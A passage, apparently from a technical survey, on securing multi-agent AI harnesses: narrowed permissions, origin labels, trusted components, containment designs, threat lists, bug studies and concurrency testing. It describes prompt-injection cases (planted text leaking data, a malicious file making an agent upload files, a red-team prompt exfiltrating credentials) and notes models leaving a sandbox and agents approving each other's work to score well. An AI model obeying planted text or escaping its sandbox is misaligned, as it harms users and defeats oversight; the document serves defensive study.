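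A workflow also has to restrict what passes between its steps. If the help-desk agent can send only a ticket number and an amount, the billing agent never sees the attacker's argument. But the system can't adapt to tasks its developers didn't foresee, and Triedman and colleagues attribute much of the value of multi-agent systems to their ability to try another approach when one fails.

A second approach is to narrow permissions each time an agent delegates work. The worker receives

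P_granted = P_user ∩ P_worker ∩ P_task,

where the sets contain what the user may do, what the worker may ever do and what this task needs. OMNI-LEAK's access control applied only the first two. A question about departments needs only the public table, so including P_task would have kept the SQL agent away from the private one.

It is hard to decide which permissions belong in P_task. If the orchestrating agent decides after reading workers' output, text planted in that output can persuade it to include too many. It is safer for code to set the limit before any agent reads outside material, and to let later delegations only remove permissions. Narrow permissions give less protection when a task needs a dangerous combination of them. For example, if a user asks the system to email payroll data to an accountant, the workers need access to both the payroll table and email, so the email permission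 should also specify the recipient.

Origin labels address this by recording where data came from. The harness attaches a label to everything an agent reads, and the agent's output receives the most restrictive label among its inputs:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(x_1) ⊔ ℓ(x_2) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(x_k).

An agent can label text with its source, such as the website a browsing agent read. A rule can then prevent text from an untrusted source from triggering an email or a payment. A worker can't remove the label by paraphrasing, because the label depends on what the worker read, not on what it wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends using labels in addition to narrow permissions.

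*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) controls the flow of information when one agent delegates work to another. A subagent can use tools, but faces restrictions after it reads untrusted data. Its answer comes back in a labelled container, which the main agent can't inspect without taking on the same label. In an earlier design, one model had tools but never saw untrusted data, and another read untrusted data but had no tools. Labels allow more useful work because the subagent doesn't have to give up tools altogether. *SafeFlow* (2026), which also controls the flow of information between agents, had the lowest rate of successful attacks among the defences tested on four benchmarks.

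The main cost of labels is that they spread. Once an agent has read sensitive or untrusted material, everything it produces carries the label, and the harness may block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this in a simulation without any language model. Each task had 20 tool calls, divided among five agents. They counted the share of calls, L, that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, and compared each arrangement of agents G with an ideal arrangement G_min, in which agents that need each other's results communicate directly:

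L_excess = L(G) − L(G_min).

With four sensitive calls, a central orchestrator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points, a hierarchy of managers by 4, and a ring of agents by 3. The central orchestrator had the largest effect because messages between workers pass through it, so it soon picks up the label and spreads it to workers that didn't need the sensitive data.

Linking every agent directly to every other added nothing, but it requires n(n − 1)/2 links for n agents. Twenty agents would need 190 links, compared with 20 for a central orchestrator, and each link is another channel to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share of labelled calls in every arrangement and is probably the easier change to make.

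These figures measure only the overhead the arrangement adds. Even the ideal arrangement had labelled calls beyond the unavoidable four, and a labelled call isn't necessarily blocked. The simulation also had no way to remove a label. A real system needs one, such as a person's approval or code that extracts a single number from an untrusted document, and attackers can target each of these exceptions.

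The next table shows how each of the three defences would fare against the two attacks. The cost of labels comes from a simulation, and the other entries are inferred from how the defences work, not from tests.

| Defence | Help-desk refund | OMNI-LEAK's email attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Stops it if code checks the refund limit before payment | Stops it if questions about staff never lead to an email step | Can't handle unforeseen tasks |
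| Permissions narrowed per delegation | Stops it if large refunds need a permission that the ticket doesn't grant | Stops it, because the question needs only the public table | Blocks work if the limit is too tight |
| Origin labels | Stops it if the label stays attached in long-term memory | Stops an email that planted text requested | With a central orchestrator, about one extra labelled call in 20 |

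A fixed workflow is the simplest choice for a routine process such as refunds, because the company already knows the steps. An assistant that handles open-ended requests can't rely on a fixed workflow, so it needs narrow permissions for each delegation, and labels wherever a task involves both untrusted text and irreversible actions.

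## Which parts of the harness to trust

Narrow permissions and origin labels protect a system only if the code that applies them works. That code is part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that the system's guarantees depend on. A component can be trusted in this sense without being reliable, as when every tool call relies on a badly written permission check.

The trusted computing base differs from one guarantee to another. Let T(g) be the set of components whose failure alone can break guarantee g. In the system that merges duplicate customer records, one guarantee might be that the report-writing worker never changes the database. T(g) then includes the orchestration code that issues credentials, but not the worker's model, because without a credential the model can't change the database whatever it outputs. Another guarantee might be that every merge joins two records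 of the same person. The first worker's model belongs to T(g) for this guarantee, since ordinary code can't reliably tell whether two similar addresses belong to one customer. If a person reviews each merge, a wrong merge happens only if both the model and the reviewer make a mistake, so neither is in T(g). The harness remains in T(g) because it shows the reviewer what to approve.

A small trusted computing base is easier to get right. If T(g) has n components and each has an independent probability p of a serious flaw, the guarantee is sound with probability

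(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, this is about 90% for ten components and 61% for fifty. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small, simple designs, a principle they called "economy of mechanism", and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, now applies their principles to agents. A second check can also help, but two checks that read the same outdated copy of a policy will fail together.

### A threat model for two workers

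A threat model lists what a system has to protect, who could damage it and how. For the record-merging system, the assets are the customer records, the database credential, the user's files and the session log. Suppose the harness runs on the user's laptop and another company operates the tool server.

| Component | Who can write to it | What the system trusts it for | Result if that trust fails |
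|---|---|---|---|
| Managed policy | Administrator | Limits that users and projects can't relax | Every session runs with the wrong limits |
| Project configuration | Anyone who can change the project | Nothing until the user accepts the folder | A stranger's program runs with the user's rights |
| Harness code | Its developer, and possibly any program running under the user's account | Checking each action and recording it | Permission checks and the log become unreliable |
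| Orchestration code | Its developer | Giving each worker only its own tools and credentials | The report writer can change the database |
| Orchestrating agent's context | The user, the workers and anyone whose text they read | Choosing sensible tasks | Workers carry out harmful tasks within their permissions |
| First worker's context | The orchestrating agent, and customers through their own records | Recognising duplicates | Wrong merges |
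| Second worker's context | The orchestrating agent, and the first worker through its summary | Describing the changes accurately | A misleading report |
| Sandbox | Whoever configures the harness | Keeping commands away from the user's files and credentials | Commands reach whatever the user's account can reach |
| Tool server | The company that operates it | Making only the requested change | Theft or damage, up to the limits of its credential |
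| Session log | The harness, and possibly other programs on the laptop | Recovery and investigation | Repeated actions or missing evidence |
| Database | The tool server, employees and other programs | Holding the current records and testing conditions as it writes | Lost or incorrect records |

The second column includes customers because, although they never use the harness, text in their address field enters the first worker's context and may pass through its summary to the other two models. It also includes employees because one who corrects an address during a merge can cause a stale check without meaning harm. A threat model limited to hostile people would omit that fault.

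The system relies on the models for judgement but not for enforcing limits. It can reduce the harm from bad judgement by giving the tool server a credential that permits only merges, and by having the database keep the original records. A misled worker could still merge the wrong customer records, but the company could undo the merge.

### Trusting the harness and defending its inputs

SafeHarness, by Lin and colleagues, treats the harness's code as sound and concentrates on the material that enters it. The paper assumes an attacker who can plant text in requests, tool outputs, tool descriptions and conversation history, but can't modify the harness's code or the model's weights. The assumption that the code is out of reach is reasonable for a hosted service whose code outsiders can't access. It is weaker on a laptop, where a hostile local tool server may be able to edit the harness's files.

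SafeHarness adds four layers of protection:

1. Inform filters text before it enters the model's context. It removes hidden characters and searches for known attack phrases. If it finds one, a second model rewrites the text, keeping the facts and removing the commands. Each piece of text also gets a label with its source and a trust level.

2. Verify examines each proposed tool call. Fixed rules give the call a risk score from 0 to 1. Low-scoring calls pass and high-scoring ones fail, while a judge model decides the rest after reading the agent's recent reasoning. If the judge is unsure, SafeHarness asks it whether the call more likely came from the user's request or from a prompt injection.

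3. Constrain limits the available tools, which it sorts into five tiers of risk: reading, writing, executing code, using the network and destructive actions. For each permitted tool, it issues a signed token that expires and allows a limited number of uses. It also signs the tool's description and blocks the tool if the description later changes.

4. Correct saves the environment and the agent's memory at intervals. After a confirmed attack, it restores the last checkpoint and withdraws the riskiest tier of tools. Further attacks remove more tiers until the agent can only read. After a run of safe actions, such as five, one tier returns.

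The layers also share information. SafeHarness records which of the last 20 actions involved a violation and computes

v = (number of actions with a violation) / 20.

If v exceeds 0.3, every later call goes to the judge model, even if its risk score is low. In a full window, this takes at least seven violations, but a single piece of suspicious text sends the next call to the judge.

SafeHarness also has a check that can go stale. In the published algorithm, Constrain tests a tool's token before Verify calls the judge model, and nothing tests the token again before the tool runs, so the token could expire while the judge model is running. A second test just before the tool runs would shorten the gap between check and use, with almost no overhead.

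The trust levels are a more serious weakness for multi-agent systems. By default, messages from other agents get medium trust and tool outputs get low trust. If a worker reads a hostile complaint and repeats its demand in a summary, the demand rises from low to medium trust unless a filter recognises it. Anthropic warns that trusting subagents' output more than raw tool results creates a new route for prompt injection.

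Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The three harnesses they tried were a single agent, an agent paired with a critic, and an agent that stores and refines skills as it works. Each task ran once without an attack and once with each of five types of attack. The next table compares SafeHarness to two alternatives, no protection and a safety policy in the system prompt. The unsafe column covers all six conditions and leaves out runs that never reached a risky decision. The last two columns give the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely.

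| Harness and mode | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, safety prompt | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Completed safely, safety prompt | Completed safely, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| Single agent, reasoning | 57.3% | 43.1% | 34.6% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Agent and critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent and critic, reasoning | 48.2% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 55.2% | 54.4% |
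| Stored skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Stored skills, reasoning | 61.8% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 47.7% | 57.5% |

SafeHarness cut unsafe behaviour by about 38% on average and successful attacks by about 42% compared with no protection, but the agents still behaved unsafely in 26% to 39% of runs. False conversation history was especially effective against the agent with stored skills, which acted unsafely about 56% of the time even with SafeHarness.

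The safety prompt did surprisingly well. In all six set-ups, it beat an external filter and a pipeline that audits the agent's reasoning. With a critic, it also led to slightly more tasks completed safely under attack than SafeHarness, which blocked more work. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to SafeHarness blocking unsafe actions, but the comparison with the prompt suggests that it blocked some useful work too.

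These results come from simulated tools and fixed attacks. An attacker who knew how SafeHarness worked might do better. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the evaluator of the results, so an unsafe action it misclassified could have gone undetected at both stages. None of the harnesses had an orchestrating agent with several workers, so the tests don't show what happens when a worker's summary contains an attack.

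### Limiting the damage when a part fails

The alternative is to assume that some part of the system will fail and to limit what it can reach. If P(c) is the probability that component c fails and D(c) is the damage it would then do, a rough measure of the total risk is

Σ P(c) · D(c).

Filtering inputs makes the models less likely to fail. Separating the parts of the system limits the damage if one of them fails, even in a way nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures in its products less likely, while the possible damage has grown as agents have gained more access.

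*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw, which can operate a user's computer and install extensions, are insecure by default. Untrusted input, extensions and privileged access share one loop, so a failure in one can expose the rest. AWS's guidance, *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, lists a similar mistake, running every agent in a single trust zone. AWS recommends dividing agents into zones by role and risk, and allowing messages between zones only along documented paths. Each zone should also sign its messages with its own key, so an agent in one zone can't forge a message from another.

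An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why filtering inputs isn't enough. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences in the model check for departures from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft no matter who wrote the prompt. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

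The table applies both approaches to failures described earlier. The entries are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Failure | Sound harness with filtered inputs | Parts with limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Project code ran before the trust prompt | Doesn't cover it, because the harness itself started the code | Limits the damage if the harness runs in a disposable environment without valuable credentials |
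| Planted text caused a data leak (OMNI-LEAK) | May catch the text or block the email | Prevents the leak if the worker can't read the private table |
| Shell commands inherited an API key | May block a command that sends the key away | Prevents theft if the key stays outside the sandbox |
| A record changed between check and write | Doesn't cover it | Limits which records a worker can damage |
| A harness repeated a payment after a crash | Doesn't cover it | Caps the loss if the account has a spending limit |
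| A tool server sent an answer to the wrong client | Doesn't cover it | Prevents it if each session has its own server |

In most of the failures in the table, the harness's code ran as its developers had written it, but they had put steps in the wrong order or relied on something that could change. Assuming that an attacker can't modify the harness is therefore not enough, because the harness also has to be correct.

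Limited access reduces the harm from these faults but doesn't repair them. A worker restricted to one customer's records can still overwrite an employee's correction to that customer's address. The repair has to be in trusted code, such as a condition the database checks as it writes. Splitting a harness into more parts can add timing faults, because each new gateway or vault may keep its own copy of a policy or permission. For an agent that reads outside text and can take irreversible actions, it makes sense to separate the parts before filtering what they read, because a filter will miss some attacks and separation limits the damage those attacks can do.

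### What existing designs leave in the trusted part

In one of Anthropic's three containment patterns, used for its chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, a program that stands between the code and the server's operating system. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the main risk is to Anthropic's own systems and other customers. Anthropic concentrated its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

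Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and originally asked for approval before any write, shell command or network access. Adding a sandbox reduced these requests by 84%. A privileged process outside the sandbox still decides which commands run inside it, so a successful prompt injection or a careless approval can let a command run unrestricted. Security therefore depends on trusting that process and, for some actions, the user's judgement.

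Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands. It runs commands in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and can access only the folders the user selects. At first the agent's loop ran there too, and no process outside could grant an exception. But Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop to the user's normal operating system, where Claude could still respond and help find the problem. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer.

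Anthropic thinks moving the loop out of the virtual machine reduces security only minimally, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems right for an attack that arrives as a shell command. A flaw in the loop itself is more dangerous after the move, because the loop now runs next to the user's files. The same is true of a hostile local tool server, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which of these servers to allow.

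Cowork also had a leak that its sandbox didn't prevent. Instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files to Anthropic's service using an attacker's API key. Cowork's network proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload, because Cowork needs that service to function. Anthropic had treated its list of permitted addresses as safe destinations, but each entry also allowed every action available at that address. Anthropic now runs a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token.

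Anthropic concludes that established components such as gVisor worked while its own additions failed. That is a good reason to use established tools instead of custom security code where they exist, but they also have to suit the way the harness uses them. Git and Yarn are mature programs, but both ran a project's code too early because of when Claude Code called them. Similarly, Cowork has to follow a file link before checking whether the path is allowed, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it.

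OpenAI built the separation into its Agents SDK for long-running agents. The SDK keeps credentials out of the sandbox and can store the agent's state outside it too. If a container fails, the harness can restore a saved copy in a new one. According to AI News, a trade publication, the design should also prevent an injected command from reaching the central control system. The trusted part still includes the harness, the stored state and the saved copies. A saved copy may contain a file that a hostile command planted, and restoring that copy would put the file in the new container.

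OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar design, with a trusted gateway and untrusted execution that can move between machines. According to the documentation, putting a whole harness in a virtual machine achieves less because the agent, the credentials and the shell stay inside the same boundary. That argument is sound, but the gateway still has to work correctly, and most of the approval flaws Santos-Grueiro collected came from OpenClaw.

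| Design | What remains in the trusted part | What a misled agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor, Anthropic's servers, network rules and internal authentication | The session's files and any connected services |
| Claude Code | The harness, the operating system's sandbox, hooks, local tool servers and some user approvals | The project folder, permitted network addresses and anything the user approves |
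| Claude Cowork | The agent's loop, local tool servers, the virtual machine software and the network proxies | The selected folders, permitted services and connected tools |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK with a separate sandbox | The harness, its credentials, the stored state and the saved copies | The sandbox's files and any tools the harness offers |

Stronger isolation can also hide attacks. The monitoring software that companies often run on employees' computers can't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

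### Do the published threat lists include timing faults?

A development team may start from a published list of threats instead of writing its own. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's general list of agent threats to systems with several agents. *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a playbook based on the guide, uses MAESTRO, a method of examining each layer of a system and then looking for threats that cross layers. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes seven layers, from the underlying models to the wider ecosystem. A revoked permission that remains active in a session could count as a cross-layer threat, but the team would have to know to look for it.

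In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 more classes of threat. They judge that OWASP's guide omits ten of these and partly covers seven. Most concern model behaviour, such as agents approving each other's work to score well or gradually drifting from the original goal. In one that concerns orchestration directly, a worker meant only to verify results inherits permission to carry out tasks. Another is that a security filter may remove context an agent needs, which is a risk for SafeHarness's rewriting step.

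None of the 17 items on the list is a race condition or a stale check. The suggested tests are more relevant because they include deliberately delaying and corrupting messages between agents, and the delays could expose a race condition.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give a much longer list in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. The lowest average scores were for non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340), where they had expected at least 2. Non-determinism here means that agents may plan differently from one run to the next, which makes it hard to show that they are safe. Race conditions also make results vary, but they come from the order of events and can occur in ordinary code.

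OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest overall, at 65.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no framework covered most of any single category. The percentage may be a share of the maximum score. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as seems likely from the averages, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

Many entries in the "Timing and Monitoring" category, one of the nine, concern gaps in logs and dashboards, so its score is weak evidence of how well the frameworks cover race conditions. Some entries do describe a mismatch between session state and platform state, such as a harness that restores a saved session without checking whether someone has altered it. An entry in another category describes the risk that agents may run under different safety settings for 10 to 15 minutes while an update spreads through a large system.

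The way Nguyen and colleagues built the list also made it less likely to include ordinary timing faults. They used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, and an expert in agent systems reviewed them. Each threat had to differ in kind from the known risks of a single AI model, and the reviewer could remove those that looked like traditional software risks. A fault such as two workers overwriting the same record could easily be excluded under these criteria, even though it is more likely with more workers.

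AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* gives more practical advice on workflow state, the record of which step a workflow has reached and what comes next. It recommends restricting who can start or change a workflow, validating the data that enters each step, logging every transition and limiting retries. It also recommends circuit breakers, which stop calls to a component that keeps failing.

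These controls would contain many failures, but they don't address race conditions. Two authorised workers can submit valid data and still overwrite each other's changes. A limit of three retries stops an endless loop, but a single retry can pay a supplier twice if the request has no idempotency key. AWS covers recovery from failures in separate guidance on reliability, so a security team that reads only the security pages could miss it.

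AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* warns that sessions sharing a memory area by default can overwrite each other's context. It recommends using separate areas for different users and sessions, and verifying a signature each time an agent reads from memory. A signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but a permission with a valid signature may still be out of date, so the agent also needs a version number or a fresh check with whoever granted the permission.

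These lists therefore cover timing faults poorly, much as the AISVS draft did before joe-b-security's proposal. This is partly because they focus on threats that are new to AI, while races and stale checks are decades old. MITRE's general catalogue already describes these faults, so a team can use it alongside an agent-specific list. In the threat model for the two workers, the team would ask, for every component, who else can change it between a check and the action that relies on it.

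## How common these faults are and how they are found

Published threat lists rarely cover timing faults, so most evidence of how often they occur comes from bug reports. Three studies from 2026 sorted reports about agent software by symptom and cause.

### Three studies of bug reports

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They collected closed GitHub reports with a linked code change, up to August 2025, and sampled 100 at random from LangChain so that it wouldn't dominate the dataset. Two of the researchers labelled the bugs independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.68 in the first batch and above 0.89 in every later one.

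Just over half of the bugs (54%) appeared as a crash or an error message. Mistakes in coordinating agents caused 16 bugs (3.9%) and concurrency caused six (1.5%). In one of the six, AutoGen didn't wait for its saves to finish, so they reached storage in the wrong order. In 14 other bugs, the framework silently ignored a user's setting. The published example is a setting for the number of graphics processors, but ignoring a permission setting in the same way would leave the user unprotected.

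*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 5,669 reports, both fixed and unfixed, from January 2023 to March 2026. The frameworks were the same except that MetaGPT replaced SmolAgents. Five experts labelled every report, with an agreement of 0.70 for causes and 0.60 for symptoms. The comparison with earlier research on deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch used 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. Crashes made up 5.5% of symptoms, compared with 51.4% in deep-learning frameworks, and wrong or missing results made up 76%, compared with 24.3%.

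Zhu and colleagues conclude that tests which look only for crashes will miss most bugs in agent frameworks. The advice to look for more than crashes is sound, but "most" is probably an exaggeration, because Zhang and colleagues found that 54% of bugs in largely the same frameworks were crashes or errors. Zhang and colleagues counted any exception as a crash or error, while Zhu and colleagues counted a crash only when a program stopped or could no longer do its main job. An exception that leaves the program running could therefore be classified as a crash or error in Zhang's study and as a wrong result in Zhu's.

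The third study, *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines bugs that appear only after a particular model response. It started from 32,373 reports about Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Filtering for bugs that involved a model call and had drawn enough discussion left 3,037, of which 255 depended on the content of the model's response. Two researchers independently labelled the same 5% of the reports and divided up the rest, so most reports initially had only one labeller.

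In 108 of the 255 bugs (42%), the agent seemed to work normally and gave no error or warning, but the result was wrong. This was true of 56 of the 82 Codex bugs. In one case, Codex automatically shortened a long conversation and left out the files it had already edited, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. Only nine bugs caused hangs. In one of them, Codex stopped a command that had run too long but missed a process the command had started. That process kept the output channel open, and Codex waited for it indefinitely.

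The table compares the categories closest to the faults in earlier sections. They overlap only roughly, and some are symptoms while others are causes.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues (sample of 1,000) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4.2% mishandled state or resources; 5.9% mismanaged the agents' context | 10.6% serialisation; 4.0% long-term memory | No single category; 4.3% followed an overlong context |
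| Concurrency | 1.5% | 5.7% | No category |
| Initialisation | 11.5% failed to install, import or start | 9.3% failed to build or start | Excluded if no model call took place |
| Environment | 2.9%, plus 8.6% from dependencies | 2.0%, plus 18.9% from misconfiguration | Excluded if no model call took place |

"Initialisation" here mostly means that the software wouldn't start. Of the 47 initialisation bugs that Zhang and colleagues found, 30 were import errors. The start-up flaws in Claude Code were different because the program started normally but ran a stranger's code too early.

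### What the counts leave out

Reported bugs are not a random sample of the bugs that exist. LangChain accounts for 9,019 of the 15,822 reports that Zhu and colleagues collected, which may reflect its popularity more than its quality. Companies that run agents privately may never report bugs publicly. Claude Code is missing from all three studies, and Chen and colleagues cite the lack of public source code or records of fixes as a reason for excluding similar products.

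The selection rules also exclude many faults that matter for security. Zhang and colleagues kept only bugs with a confirmed fix and acknowledge that this leaves out silent and unreported failures. Zhu and colleagues dropped security advisories that described a danger without an observed failure. Chen and colleagues required a linked code change or several commenters, so a fault that affected only one user was unlikely to be included.

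Timing faults are especially likely to disappear along the way, because a maintainer who can't reproduce a fault may close the report. If a race goes wrong in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 2% chance of appearing in 20 runs and a 95% chance of appearing in about 3,000. Each run of an agent may take several minutes and incur a charge for the model. The low shares for concurrency faults are therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare, particularly as most TOCTOU-Bench tasks contained a gap in which one could occur.

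Bug counts also don't measure severity. In a table like the one above, an import error that delays thousands of developers by ten minutes each would count as one bug, and so would the connection fault that exposed ChatGPT subscribers' payment details.

### Was it the model, an agent or the coordination code?

Research on failures in multi-agent systems first focused on what the agents did rather than on the software around them. An influential early study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, classified failures in how agents carry out tasks. According to *TraceFix* (2026), by Xia, Li and colleagues, that study traced many of the failures to gaps in specification and orchestration, such as agents that stop too early, rather than to one agent's poor reasoning. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that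 such classifications largely omit concurrency, because current benchmarks don't make agents compete for shared state.

Later work tries to find the step that caused a failure. This is hard because an early mistake can spread through several agents and hide its origin, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails:

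t* = min { t : every continuation after step t fails }.

One definition assigns responsibility to the agent that acted at t*, the step where the earliest decisive error occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also looks for the earliest decisive error and assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Neither definition can attribute a failure to the code that connects the agents.

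*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) has the same omission. It uses hand-labelled failures from four systems directed by GPT-4o and attributes most failures in each system, up to 79.0%, to the orchestrating agent. But each failure had to be labelled as either a planning error by the orchestrating agent or a tool error by a worker, so a message that the harness dropped would have had to be labelled as one of these.

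Finding the step that caused a failure can also require rerunning the task many times. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) avoids this by building a graph of causes from a single log. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts which events are worth replaying. On unfamiliar kinds of logs, its top five suggestions included 93% of the events that replay would have marked as having a large effect.

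Developers and users often disagree about where a fault lies. In the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it in 168 cases. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 and blamed the model in 39. In one dispute, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that Codex record the file's version and check it before writing, much like the version guards described earlier. An OpenAI developer answered that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

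Asking whether a change to the harness would prevent the damage is more useful than asking who is to blame. Developers can test a change by saving the model response that triggered the fault and feeding it to both the old and the new harness. If only the old harness fails, the change works for that response, even if a better model would never have produced it.

### Two agents and one task

To catch a fault that doesn't crash, a test needs a precise statement of what must always hold. Such a statement is called an invariant. For a shared task list, a natural choice is that no task has two owners. If W(t) is the set of agents working on task t, the invariant is

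|W(t)| ≤ 1 for every task t, at every moment.

Suppose each agent claims a task by checking that the task's owner field is empty, writing its own name there, and starting work. The table shows an interleaving (an order in which two agents' steps can mix) that breaks the invariant.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Owner field | Agents at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the field: empty | | Empty | None |
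| 2 | | Reads the field: empty | Empty | None |
| 3 | Writes "A" | | A | None |
| 4 | Starts work | | A | A |
| 5 | | Writes "B" | B | A |
| 6 | | Starts work | B | A and B |

The owner field never contains two names, so a test that checks only the task list would pass at every step. The test also has to record which agents have started work.

The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* would attribute the failure to agent B at step 2, because from then on both agents will write their names and begin. But B only read a task list, as its instructions required. The fix belongs in the code that handles claims, which should check that the field is empty and write the name in one indivisible operation.

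Each agent's claim has two steps that matter, a read and a write, and two agents can interleave them in six ways. Four of the six break the invariant. A developer could still run the system for weeks without seeing a failure, because the orders are not equally likely. If the agents start a second apart and a claim takes five milliseconds, one claim will almost always finish before the other begins. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of steps and agents. Two agents with ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents can do so in more than five trillion.

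Even with an indivisible claim, the invariant is too strict for a system that replaces stalled workers, because the old worker may resume. Such a system can use fencing tokens to enforce a weaker rule, under which the database accepts changes for a task only from its latest owner.

### Checking every state and forcing the order

A test can check an invariant after each recorded change instead of waiting for the final answer. For lost updates, *S-Bus* (2026) gives the condition that both agents write against the same version of an item and neither rereads it after the first write. A program can check this from the log alone, without judging whether the agents' text makes sense. A similar test could check that no tool server starts before the user accepts the folder, and one that checked the model's context would have exposed the idle-session caching fault.

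Khan ran a checker of this kind on 300 sessions with GPT-4o. Agents wrote results based on outdated data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan had designed the 1% task to produce little conflict and the 100% task to produce a lot, so these figures show that the checker responds to conflict, not how common conflict is. Existing software provides stronger evidence. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test, and showed LangGraph carrying out the effects of tool calls out of order.

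A checker finds only faults that occur during the runs it monitors. Controlled concurrency testing triggers such faults by choosing which part of a program runs next. It either works through the possible execution orders systematically or samples them at random (*REINS*, 2026). *REINS* uses AI agents to guide the search, but the technique and the evidence for it come from conventional multithreaded programs.

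In an agent system, a developer could force the order in the table by making the task list delay its replies until both agents have asked who owns the task. Saved responses can replace the models so that the agents behave identically each time. One run can then expose a fault that might otherwise take thousands of runs to find. The tests of commit guards described earlier used a similar method. Khan also tested small programs without language models under event orders chosen to cause faults. The unprotected versions failed in all 1,000 runs for each of three faults, and the protected versions never failed.

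### Replaying recorded runs

Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) is a tool that lets developers turn a recorded failure into a permanent test. It saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. The developer then chooses which of these to run again with new code, and Chronicle supplies the saved output for the rest. For example, a developer can test a new limit on refunds by replaying the model's original request for an excessive refund and running the refund tool live.

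Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents with simulated models. In all six, the tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repair. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, of which 82 altered what the tool did with the recorded input. Chronicle detected 51 of the 82. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, and none let the unsafe action through. A simpler test that replayed every saved output detected none of the changes, because it never ran the tool.

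Chronicle is less suitable for finding race conditions. It doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, and it checks how often each step occurs but doesn't always check the order. A replay can therefore pass even if two agents have swapped places. Each recording also covers only one input, so each test protects only against a repeat of one incident.

### Killing components between steps

Fault injection causes a failure on purpose, for instance by stopping a process or dropping a reply. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends it for communication faults that are too rare or too dependent on timing to wait for. Engineers have long used the method in conventional distributed systems, where they also apply it to live services. There are now measurements from agent software too.

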